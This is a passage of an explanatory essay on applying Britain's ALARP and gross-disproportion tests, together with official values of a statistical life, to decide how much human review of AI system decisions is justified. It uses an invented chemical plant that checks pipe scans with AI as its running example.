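# ALARP, gross disproportion and the value of a statistical life as benchmarks for spending on human review of AI decisions

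## What does "reasonably practicable" mean, and why ask it of human review?

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is the standard that British safety law sets for most risks arising from work. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators apply the standard to chemical works, offshore platforms, building sites and nuclear power stations. It can also serve as a benchmark for spending on people to check artificial intelligence (AI) systems' decisions before they take effect.

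Suppose a chemical company scans its pipework with ultrasound and uses an AI system to mark each length of pipe as sound or due for replacement. If the system passes a badly corroded pipe, the pipe may burst and kill people nearby. An engineer could check every scan before the company acts on the results, but this would cost money and might leave part of the plant idle. The company could instead have engineers check one scan in ten, only the scans with the lowest confidence scores, or none. Someone has to decide how many checks are enough, and defend that number if a pipe bursts.

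The company is invented, but it uses AI in an ordinary way. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has looked at about 250 cases of AI in the industries it covers. Advanced inspection and failure monitoring were among the main uses, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*.

### Human review as a safety measure

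Human review here means a check by a person who can change or stop an AI decision before it takes effect. Defined this way, it is a safety measure, like a guard rail on a walkway. It adds wage costs and slows decisions. Its benefit is the harm it prevents, which depends on how often the system makes harmful errors, how bad they are, and what share of them the reviewer catches (the detection rate, d).

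The comparison with a guard rail is imperfect because a reviewer's attention, unlike a rail's strength, varies with the time of day. Some people also want a human involved for reasons that have little to do with errors. They may think, for instance, that a person should answer for a decision that makes somebody lose their job. A test that counts only harm prevented gives no weight to such reasons, but it can change the question from whether there should be human oversight to how much there should be.

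For the chemical company this is already a legal question. HSE says in its statement on AI that health and safety law applies whatever the technology, because it sets objectives without prescribing methods. A firm whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk and put in controls that reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The minutes of HSE's January 2026 board meeting also record that duty-holders, whom HSE defines as the people or organisations that create the risk, must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI (HSE, 2026).

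None of this includes a figure for human review. HSE's scientists are still working on the methods. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), for example, aims to adapt traditional risk assessment to autonomous systems driven by AI. HSE's regime does not apply when an AI system refuses a loan or stops a welfare payment and there is no danger to anyone's health or safety from work, so the ALARP test can be used there only by analogy.

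### The two scales

The phrase "reasonably practicable" got its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a death in a coal mine. Two sections of the Coal Mines Act 1911 together gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners moved along. According to CASCAIDr's (2017) summary of the case, an owner who breached that duty could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

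A miner named Edwards died when a mine roadway's supports gave way. The National Coal Board, the state body that then ran Britain's mines, argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would cost too much. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010), a safety-law blog's account of the case, the deciding point was that the Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it.

The test for "reasonably practicable" still comes from Lord Justice Asquith's 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The mine owner must weigh "the quantum of risk" against the sacrifice that the precaution involves, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

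The risk on the first scale depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The second scale includes delays to the plant as well as expenses such as an engineer's salary. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the fullest official account of how the regulator reasons, counts the costs of installing, running and maintaining a measure, along with any production lost as a direct result. It subtracts savings, such as the value of damage that the measure prevents. A firm may not use the price of a deluxe version if a standard one would be adequate. HSE also disregards a firm's ability to pay, so a company close to insolvency would do the same calculation as a rich one. The chemical company could therefore count its reviewers' wages and the idle hours, minus the value of the equipment and output that their checks save.

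Because the test is gross disproportion, a measure may be required even when its costs exceed its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, starts from the presumption that the duty-holder will adopt the measure. It gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Most real decisions lie between these, and HSE concedes that no simple formula settles them.

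The point about the roadways applies to AI almost unchanged. Nobody needs to require a company to review every output, so the expense of doing that is not a relevant objection. The company has to find out which outputs need checking by assessing where the system's errors occur and what effects they would have.

British statutes mostly use "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) where engineers use ALARP, and HSE treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the corresponding phrase for doses in radiation protection. HSE applies the same test of gross disproportion to ALARA duties as to ALARP, so in Britain the two differ more in origin and field of use than in strictness.

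### Who has to prove it

Although Edwards was a civil case and the modern duties are criminal law, Parliament kept the burden of proof on the defendant, as the Court of Appeal had. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a defendant accused of failing in such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

The order of events in court makes this a heavy burden. The prosecution has to prove only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, and need not identify the precaution the employer should have taken. The employer then has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*.

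Defendants in criminal cases do not usually have to prove anything, and section 40 drew objections early. In February 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants would already have considered what was practicable, as their statutory duty required (Hansard, 1975). Courts later disagreed about whether the reverse burden could stand, until the Court of Appeal upheld it in Davies v Health and Safety Executive in December 2002. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof* describes that ruling as apparently settling the matter.

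Walker's reason fits AI rather well, because the company that runs the system has the logs and can test how often the system passes a bad pipe and how often its engineers notice. An outsider has no logs and cannot run these tests. If the company has never measured these things, it cannot say what more review would have achieved, so it will struggle to show that more review would have been grossly disproportionate. Under section 40, this lack of evidence counts against the company.

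### Three bands of risk

How much a duty-holder must do to reduce a risk also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. HSE sorts risks into three bands, in a framework it calls the tolerability of risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended giving the public guidance on what risks are tolerable, and HSE published the first version of the framework, for nuclear power, in February 1988. *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended it to all work hazards in 2001.

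For the risk of death to an individual, the boundaries are these:

| Band | Worker, risk of death per year | Member of the public, risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless the duty-holder reduces the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The duty-holder reduces the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
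| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually seeks nothing more, but the legal duty remains |

A risk is "tolerable" if society will live with it for some benefit, even if people are not content with it, provided that someone is controlling it properly.

The three bands combine different ideas of fairness and efficiency. The top band is based mainly on equity, the principle that there is a level of risk to which nobody should expose another person, whatever the profit. The lower bands depend mainly on weighing costs against benefits. A third idea, that firms should use the best available control technology, has a secondary role in all three bands. HSE combines these ideas because each has problems when used alone. Pure cost-benefit reasoning sets no limit on the risk to any one person, while a rule that always demanded the best technology would require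 furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

HSE says the numbers are guidelines to be used with common sense, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", since even dangerous trades have risks well below them. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of a fatal accident was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding fishing at sea) and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE proposes a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once, under which any single major industrial activity is intolerable if its chance of killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Public concern can also outweigh a low average risk. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, a rate inside the broadly acceptable band, yet HSE pursued landlords who skipped safety checks on heating systems, because the danger fell on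 tenants who had little say in it.

To decide whose risk the duty-holder should measure, HSE uses hypothetical persons, such as the person most exposed to the hazard, and constructs enough of them to cover every group at risk. An average over everyone would hide a high risk to one group. For example, the AI system at the chemical works may make few errors overall but make most of them on one type of pipe, in which case the crew who work beside that pipe face nearly all the danger.

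If leaving the scans to the AI system put the company's most exposed worker at a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year, the company would have to add checks, reduce the risk in some other way, or stop, whatever the price of review. In the middle band, it would pay for more checks until it could show that the price of another was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the lowest band, HSE would probably not press for more, but the company would still have to add any check that cost next to nothing.

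All of these limits concern death. HSE has proposed no such numbers for most other harms, so the bands are of little direct use for an AI system that can ruin people without killing them.

### Good practice first, arithmetic second

HSE expects duty-holders to begin with relevant good practice, the established safeguards that it recognises as satisfying the law for a given hazard, so they mostly do not spend their time calculating probabilities and costs. Duty-holders can find these safeguards in legislation, Approved Codes of Practice and government guidance, and HSE will also consider publications from standards bodies and trade or professional associations. A firm that wants to use a different method must show that it controls the risk at least as well.

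Whoever established the good practice is assumed to have already weighed cost against risk, so each firm need not do it again. This makes the requirement somewhat rigid. If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the guard has to be there however briefly the machine runs. Likewise, if a recognised standard called for an engineer's signature on every scan, the chemical company would need the signature or something equally effective, even if it used its AI system for an hour a week.

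When good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit, the duty-holder reasons from what HSE calls first principles. They follow whatever good practice does apply, then look for anything more that would reduce the risk. Common sense is often enough to decide whether an extra measure is worth the sacrifice it requires. A formal cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both the risk reduction and the sacrifice in money, is used only in the less obvious cases. HSE's examples are high-hazard industries and new technology with potentially serious consequences.

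Under HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, such an analysis also cannot be the sole argument in an ALARP decision, and nobody may use it to undermine existing standards. Duty-holders should vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, especially when they want to show that a further measure is not required. This caution is justified because the estimates can be very uncertain. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, warned that an estimate of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The error rate of an AI system at a new site, on equipment unlike anything in its training data, could easily be as uncertain.

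HSE responds to such uncertainty by leaning towards safety. The less anyone knows about how likely an accident is, the more weight HSE gives to how bad it would be, and at the extreme it assumes that the accident will happen. This favours generous human review when a company has just installed an AI system, with cuts later if the records justify them.

HSE also warns its staff that ALARP does not entitle them to insist on every conceivable barrier. A firm must have a second engineer check the first only if the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the few extra errors that the second would catch. The methods of a handful of unusually careful firms do not set the standard for everyone else unless HSE has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice. A risk that is ALARP has not been eliminated, so a pipe may still burst at a plant that has done everything the law requires.

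HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors since 2025 and has moved the older texts to the National Archives. It is also turning the tolerability framework into web pages, and says there is "no intent to change the principles". The statutory duty and the judgment in Edwards do not depend on that guidance.

For now, human review of AI is one of the cases where a calculation has a legitimate role. HSE says it wants to reach a point, as benchmarks develop, where the risk from AI is no longer novel and firms manage it like any other. Until those benchmarks exist, a firm working out its review floor, the least human review the rule requires of it, often has no recognised standard to copy and must reason from first principles.

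Doing that in money requires two numbers. The value of a statistical life (VSL), which British bodies call the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If an average person would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is £1 million, roughly HSE's figure in 2001. The disproportion factor (F) is the ratio of cost to benefit above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE has never fixed a single value for F, although the government now plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation as part of its nuclear reforms, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. If F were 1, the test would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the chemical company could stop adding checks once another pound spent on them prevented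 less than a pound's worth of harm. If F were 3, it would have to continue until another pound prevented less than about 33 pence worth of harm.

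## What is a prevented death worth in official analysis?

The definition of the value of a statistical life (VSL) amounts to a simple division:

VSL = average willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* gives an example in which people would pay an average of $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If 100,000 people each paid $50, they would raise $5 million and prevent one death among them on average, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this example is $5 million.

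The $5 million in this example is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk, not a price anyone has put on their own life. Someone who would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk might well give up everything they own to remove a 1 in 2 risk. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls a statistical life "an accounting fiction" that combines many small reductions in risk. He contrasts it with the lives of miners trapped underground or sailors in a stricken submarine, where the authorities rarely even mention the cost of a rescue.

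The chemical company's engineers would be reducing a small risk to each of the many people near the pipework, and nobody would ever find out whose life their checks saved. A VSL is therefore the right kind of number for deciding how many scans to check, but not for deciding whether to rescue a worker after a pipe has burst.

### How researchers find out what people would pay

Some researchers ask people directly how much they value a reduction in risk. They might describe a city of 10,000 people where a new regulation would prevent one death a year, then ask each respondent the most they would pay for it. Alternatively, they name a cost, ask for a yes or no vote, and vary the cost between groups to see how support falls as the price rises. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between programmes that differ in cost, size of risk reduction and cause of death, and researchers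 infer from the choices how much respondents value each feature.

Surveys can include adults of any age, in work or not, and the researcher can state the exact size of the risk. Their main weakness is that nobody has to pay, so people may name sums they would never pay in practice. People also find small probabilities hard to judge. *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2019) reviews a long series of studies in which the amounts people offered barely changed with the size of the risk. If people would pay $50 whether a measure removed a risk of 1 in 100,000 or 2 in 100,000, a researcher could raise the official VSL from $2.5 million to $5 million just by asking about the smaller risk.

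Wage-risk studies avoid hypothetical questions by comparing pay in jobs with different death rates. If one job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, pays $1,000 more and is otherwise identical to another, the workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs always differ in other ways too, and the main difficulty is separating the premium for danger from the effects of skill, location, union membership and other factors. The OECD describes an Australian study whose estimates were A$9.7 million and A$34.9 million under different versions of the same statistical model. Workers may also misjudge how dangerous their jobs are. Wage data leave out children and retired people, and they mostly cover sudden accidents, so they are little help in valuing the risk of a cancer that appears decades after exposure.

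Consumer-market studies look at what people spend to protect themselves, for example on safer cars, fire alarms or homes in cleaner areas. These studies cover many more people than wage data do. However, they depend on the assumption that buyers know how much each product reduces their risk and keep buying safety until a little more is no longer worth its price to them. In a US housing study that the OECD cites, a 67-year-old could cut their annual risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for less than $3,453 a year by living somewhere healthier. That works out at under $3.5 million per statistical life, far below comparable estimates from jobs and cars.

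### Counting years instead of deaths

A VSL gives every prevented death the same weight, whether the person would have lived another sixty years or another six months. The alternative, the value of a life year (VOLY), assigns a monetary value to each year of life. Analysts usually calculate it by spreading a VSL over the years that an average person has left. Spread evenly over 40 years, $5 million comes to $125,000 a year. Discounting future years at 3% raises this to about $216,000, because later years then count for less and the value per year must be higher to reach the same total. A few researchers have asked people directly what they would pay to live longer.

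The two measures differ most when a policy mainly protects the very young or the very old. At a flat $125,000 per year of life, preventing the death of someone with 60 years left is worth $7.5 million, and preventing the death of someone with 10 years left is worth $1.25 million. With the VSL, preventing either death is worth $5 million.

Life years suit hazards such as air pollution, which shortens lives gradually. A burst pipe kills whoever is nearby, mostly people with an ordinary number of years left, so the chemical company would get similar results from either measure. For an AI system that helps choose treatments for very elderly patients, the choice of measure could change the justified spending on review severalfold.

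### The current figures

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the total cost to society of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is human cost, a money value for the loss of life and quality of life. The other £570,000 is financial cost, such as lost output, medical care, insurance and legal expenses. Employers bear about a twentieth of the total. HSE recommends testing how much results change with different values, because the estimates are very uncertain.

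The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) relies on a method the department adopted in 2013. The department started from $9.1 million for 2012 and has since adjusted that figure only for growth in prices and real incomes.

The broadest evidence is in the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, a meta-analysis launched in October 2025. It covers more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries, and bases its recommended values on about 2,400 estimates made between 2009 and 2023. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives those values and the rules for adapting them to individual countries.

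| Source | Who the value covers | Value of preventing one death | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Workers in Great Britain | £2.264 million, including £1.694 million human cost | 2025 |
| US Department of Transportation | United States | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| OECD | United States | $8.5 million | 2022 |
| OECD | European Union | $8.4 million | 2022 |
| OECD | All OECD members | $7.1 million | 2022 |
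| OECD | World | $2.7 million | 2022 |
| OECD | Low- and middle-income countries | About $1 million | 2022 |

These values are less certain than they look in a table. The OECD's previous recommendation for member countries, from 2012, would be $4.6 million after adjustment for inflation and growth, and its new figure is more than 50% higher. The OECD attributes the increase to changes in data and method. It now includes evidence from wages and purchases as well as surveys, excludes studies from before 2009 when setting its values, and recommends an average rather than a median.

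### Why the American figure is so much higher

At about $1.30 to the pound, HSE's total is just under $3 million, so the US Department of Transportation's figure is nearly five times as high. The gap is wider if the comparison uses only HSE's human cost, which is closer to what a VSL measures.

Richer people pay more for safety, which explains part of the difference. But output per head in the United States is only about one and a half times Britain's, so if the VSL rose in proportion to income, the American figure would be higher by the same ratio.

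The two governments also rely on different kinds of evidence. In *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), commissioned by HSE, the former Treasury economist Spackman notes that the United States puts more weight on wage-risk studies and Britain on surveys. Spackman considers the problems with wage data "no less serious" than those with surveys. The OECD found that the choice between surveys and observed behaviour made no significant difference to its results overall, so surveys do not necessarily produce lower values than wage studies.

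Much of the gap therefore seems to come from which studies each government chose and kept using. For 2022 the US Department of Transportation used $12.5 million, while the OECD recommends $8.5 million for the United States. British output per head is close to the OECD average, so the OECD's rule of scaling by income would give Britain a value of around $7 million in 2022 prices, more than twice HSE's. HSE's figure is still based on a survey from 1997.

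### The survey of 167 people

Carthy and colleagues, including the economists Susan Chilton, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, interviewed 167 people that year and published the results in 1999. Because people struggle to price a tiny change in the risk of death, the team split the task in two. Respondents said how much they would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury and how much compensation they would want for enduring it. They also compared a risk of injury with a risk of death and adjusted one until the two seemed equally bad.

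The researchers then chained the answers together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman would pay £10,000 to avoid an injury, and that she thinks a 1% chance of the injury is as bad as a 0.01% chance of dying. She therefore treats death as 100 times worse than the injury, which implies a value of £1 million for a prevented death. The actual calculation was more elaborate because it also had to reconcile what people would pay with what they would accept as compensation.

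Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, has argued for years that the result is invalid. The most damaging objection is in Thomas and Vaughan (2015), *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions to the valuation of human life*. Carthy's respondents considered both a milder and a more severe injury, so there are two ways to calculate how much money each person would trade for a lower chance of the severe one: directly, from their answers about that injury, or indirectly, through the milder one. A sound method would give the same result both ways, but Thomas and Vaughan found that the results were very different and barely correlated.

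They also calculated how much wealth the respondents' answers implied. The sums were implausibly low, and the average for the same people differed depending on whether the calculation used the severe or the milder injury.

The survey team published two replies. In the first, as quoted by Thomas and Vaughan, Chilton and colleagues acknowledge "a definite and seemingly systematic divergence between direct and indirect estimates" and accept that the implied wealths are "ridiculously low", but still defend the method. Jones-Lee and Loomes then questioned whether anyone should deduce a person's wealth from such answers. They suggested that the equation for how much people value money may hold only above a certain level of wealth, with a different equation below it. Thomas and Vaughan answer that joining two equations puts an unrealistic kink in the curve. They add that this dispute is secondary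 because Jones-Lee and Loomes did not contest the failed consistency check.

Spackman, who has written several studies with Jones-Lee, defends surveys on broader grounds, saying that they test people's attitudes to risk, have been developed and reviewed over a long period, and let critics see where the numbers come from. He concedes that they are far from above criticism. He also says that the British figure has never been significantly contentious within government, though this is better evidence that government accepts the figure than that it is accurate.

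Balmford and colleagues, advised by Loomes, later tried the chained method on larger samples, first with 300 parents and then with a nationally representative sample of 996. In the larger study, they compared the usual calculation, which goes straight from an injury or illness to death, with one that adds a more serious health state in between. The extra step should not change the VSL, but the comparison revealed anomalies. They concluded that chaining has many advantages over asking people to price small risks directly, but they do not think a robust method exists yet.

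Thomas's best-known complaint, made in *Lessons from political opinion polls*, is that the survey had too few respondents. Thomas argues that it needed at least 2,000 to 3,000, and that the official figure is less than a quarter of what it should be. The sample was small, but a small sample makes an estimate imprecise without making it too low, and the anomalies among Balmford's 996 parents suggest that more respondents would not have fixed the method. The failed consistency check is the stronger objection and a good reason to distrust the British figure, but it does not show whether the figure is too high or too low. The OECD's much larger collection of studies is better evidence that it is too low.

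### The J-value

Thomas's alternative, the J-value (J for judgement), does not use surveys of what people would pay. Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, define it as the actual cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend. Spending is justified if J is 1 or less.

The reasonable maximum comes from an index of life quality that rises with income and with life expectancy. In the version that Spackman reviewed, the index is G raised to the power q, multiplied by X. G is average income, X is the average number of years left (with a discount for later years), and q is a number that comes from how people divide their time between work and leisure. A safety measure increases X but reduces G, because somebody has to pay for it. For small changes, these effects cancel out when each person gives up this much income a year:

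maximum sacrifice = (G ÷ q) × (gain in life expectancy ÷ X)

Suppose average income is £30,000 and q is 0.183, one of the values Thomas's team has calculated for Britain. A safety measure extends people's remaining 40 years of life by 0.01%, or about a day and a half. Without discounting, each person could reasonably give up about £16 a year for it. The measure would be worth buying at £10 a year each, where J is about 0.6, but not at £30, where J is about 1.8.

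Spackman calculated that early versions of the method implied a value two to three times the British figure then in use. Thomas later arrived at £8.59 million per prevented death, against an official figure of about £1.8 million, according to the news site The London Economic. He points out that his figure is close to the American value. The J-value is also useful for comparing immediate deaths with deaths many years later, such as those from radiation. Researchers have used it to study whether people living near Chernobyl and Fukushima should have moved away after the nuclear accidents.

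Spackman objected that the method treats the value of a lower risk as equal to the welfare a person would enjoy over the rest of their life, when what matters, in his view, is how people feel about risk. It also infers people's preferences from their working hours, although many have little say in how long they work, and much income does not come from wages. If the government wanted to value deaths by the time lost, he argued, it could use the life-year values health economists had already developed. He also complained that the equation produces its answer "as if by magic", so users cannot easily see what value of a life they have applied.

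Thomas and Jones (2011), in *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"*, welcomed the discussion but rejected the review as a basis for judging the J-value method. They found serious omissions, disagreements with mainstream economics and an apparent bias against innovation in the review.

Jones-Lee and Chilton raised a different difficulty in 2017. In Britain a 40-year-old has about a 14 in 10,000 chance of dying within a year, and an 80-year-old about 660 in 10,000. They asked which of these risks a 40-year-old would prefer to halve. Halving the risk at 80 adds about six times as much life expectancy as halving the risk at 40, even though many people die before 80. Yet a 40-year-old might reasonably prefer to be safer now, and a measure that counts only life expectancy would not reflect that preference.

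Thomas and Waddington reply that the comparison leaves out cost. The reduction at 80 is about 40 times larger, so it would cost far more. Under J, helping the 40-year-old would therefore be preferable, as it would be if the reductions were the same size. They also show that the method can handle risks that change over many years. Their reply deals with the example fairly well but does not quite answer the objection, because people may care about when a risk is reduced as well as how much life they gain. Finding out whether they do requires some evidence about what they want.

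For a firm deciding how many AI decisions to check, the disagreement matters mainly because the justified spending rises in proportion to the value of a prevented death. The firm could calculate with HSE's figure, then with two and four times that figure, which roughly covers the OECD's and Thomas's values. If the extra checks are worth their cost even at HSE's figure, the firm does not need to decide which value is right.

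### Plans for a new British survey

In 2020 several of the survey's defenders agreed that Britain needed new numbers. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), including Spackman, wrote *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* for a group of government bodies brought together by HSE. They reported that the British values for preventing a death and for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year of life in full health, came from "a very small sample-survey" of the 1990s. Thomas and Vaughan note that a 2011 report by some of the same people had advised against any early large study, so the 2020 view was a change of position.

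Chilton and colleagues first searched existing research for a reliable value of a life year. Estimates ranged from £216 to £230,113, and only three studies had surveyed British people to estimate this value. There was also no suitable British data on actual behaviour, so they recommended a new survey with a broadly representative sample.

The study still proposes chaining. Respondents would value gains in life expectancy of between a few hours and a few months, and researchers would combine their answers about money, risk and time to derive all three official values, for a prevented death, a life year and a QALY. The study does not assume that the results would be valid. It warns that chaining may magnify the effect of people's vague or inconsistent preferences, and it recommends intensive pilot work.

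Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026) develop this proposal in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*. They use gains in life expectancy as the common unit and add people's preferences about health, so that the three values are consistent for each individual. Departments could then keep using whichever value suits their work without contradicting one another. Thomas's J-value also counts gains in life expectancy, but it prices them from national statistics, while Nielsen and colleagues would ask people to value them. Their article offers a framework, but no new data and no replacement for the current British figure.

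### Should the value depend on age or income?

Official analysts mostly apply one value to everyone in a country. One argument for varying it by age is that an older person loses fewer years by dying, but studies disagree about whether older people would pay less to avoid risk. Some find that willingness to pay rises through early adulthood and falls later. The OECD considers the evidence mixed and recommends no adjustment. However, Balmford and colleagues found that parents put significantly higher values on preventing a child's death than an adult's.

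The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an analysis in which the lives of people over 70 counted for 37% less. This age adjustment proved unpopular in 2003, when newspapers called it the "senior death discount". The EPA dropped it, and Congress then prohibited federal agencies from adjusting for age in cost-benefit analysis, according to the OECD.

Using the same VSL at every age only partly solves the problem. Chilton and colleagues point out that a government will still value safety inconsistently across projects if it also uses a fixed value per life year, as Britain does. A 75-year-old will count as much as a 25-year-old in a road scheme assessed by deaths prevented, but much less in a health programme assessed by life years gained.

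Income has a clearer effect on willingness to pay, and analysts treat it differently within countries and between them. Spackman describes a British convention of ignoring the incomes of the people at risk, so preventing a death is valued the same in a poor town as in a rich one. Between countries, the OECD recommends scaling the VSL in proportion to output per head, so a country with half the average income of its group would use half the group's value. Because the strength of this link is uncertain, the OECD also suggests testing a weaker one for rich countries and a stronger one for poorer countries. In the same example, these would give about 71% and 35% of the group's value, respectively.

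This scaling makes some sense for a government spending its own citizens' money, since a poor country that paid American prices for safety would have less left for food or schools. The case is weaker when a company in a rich country sells the same AI system everywhere and reviews the system's decisions from one office. Scaling by income would justify fewer checks for users in poorer countries, even though each check cost the company the same. The OECD allows a single value across several countries when the aim is to give similar deaths similar consideration.

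### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

For decades the EPA used the VSL to work out what its air pollution rules were worth. Most of the benefit came from preventing early deaths, mainly by reducing ozone and fine particles, often called soot. In 2024, for example, the agency tightened the national limit on fine particles and estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and yield up to $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent.

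On 12 January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put money values on the health benefits of reducing these two pollutants. The change came in the analysis for a new rule on stationary combustion turbines (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). That rule also weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines that burn fossil fuels (WBHM, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*). The agency will still estimate how much pollution its rules prevent and put a money value on the rules' costs to industry.

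The EPA's main reason was uncertainty: it said that its earlier analyses had given the public "false precision and confidence", especially by presenting single estimates, and that the effects had become less certain as pollution fell. It also questioned whether to count health benefits in places that already met the national limits, and objected that most of the claimed benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants had come from cutting soot and ozone. It said it might return to money values once it had enough confidence in its models.

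In a detailed rebuttal, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the research institute Resources for the Future points out that the EPA had been publishing ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly supported its methods. The national limits are a policy choice, and the evidence shows harm below them. Costs are uncertain too, but the turbine analysis covers that uncertainty in only six lines and still reports the costs in dollars. The institute argues that putting a price on only one side of the comparison will favour weaker rules.

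Joe Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg Law that the agency's decision to stop considering the monetary health benefits of reducing air pollution deprives the public of key information (*Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*). Mary Rice, a lung specialist at Harvard, worries about what the decision could mean for people's health (Feldscher 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

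The objection about one-sided pricing seems right. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to give a wide range, and leaving the benefit out of the total has the same effect as setting it at zero. Under British safety law, by contrast, gaps in a duty-holder's evidence count against the duty-holder.

A legal challenge to the EPA's decision might not succeed. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the same air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that agencies such as the EPA have to consider both benefits and costs, but that the courts have not told them how. His law firm, Bracewell (2026), republished the comments.

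The EPA does not appear to have reversed its decision so far. On the separate issue of the soot limit itself, a federal appeals court unanimously refused in June 2026 to let the agency abandon the stricter 2024 limit, as Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. The agency now has until early 2027 to put that limit into effect, according to Silva (2026) in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*. Other parts of the US government still price deaths in the usual way, and the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million took effect in March 2026, two months after the EPA's announcement.

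## When is a cost grossly disproportionate?

A duty-holder may refuse a safety measure only if

cost ÷ benefit > F

where F is the disproportion factor. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft guide to what belongs in a company's calculation, has the test in this form. Both amounts are in money, with any savings subtracted from the cost. Analysts often work per death instead. They divide the cost by the number of deaths the measure would prevent, then compare the result with the official value of preventing one. If a measure costs £10 million for each death it prevents and the official value is £2 million, the ratio is 5. The company could refuse the measure if F were 3, but not if F were 10.

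### The rules of thumb

HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Its staff judge each case separately, guided by rules of thumb that HSE traces to its submission to the 1987 Sizewell B inquiry. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public.

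In its note for inspectors of hazardous installations, HSE uses a sliding scale for the disproportion factor, from 1 or 2 for risks that are almost broadly acceptable to at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable band. Between these points, inspectors use their professional judgment. In *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, the HSE inspector Rushton (2006) told pipeline operators that the factor is rarely above about 30.

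Companies have to choose a disproportion factor, so industries have developed conventions. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, recommends a factor of 10 to members that have not set their own. It also describes the method that Ireland's energy regulator requires, in which the factor must be at least 2 and any factor below 10 needs a robust justification.

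| Source | Situation | F |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, from Sizewell B | Workers | Up to 3 |
| HSE, from Sizewell B | Public, low risk | 2 |
| HSE, from Sizewell B | Public, high risk | 10 |
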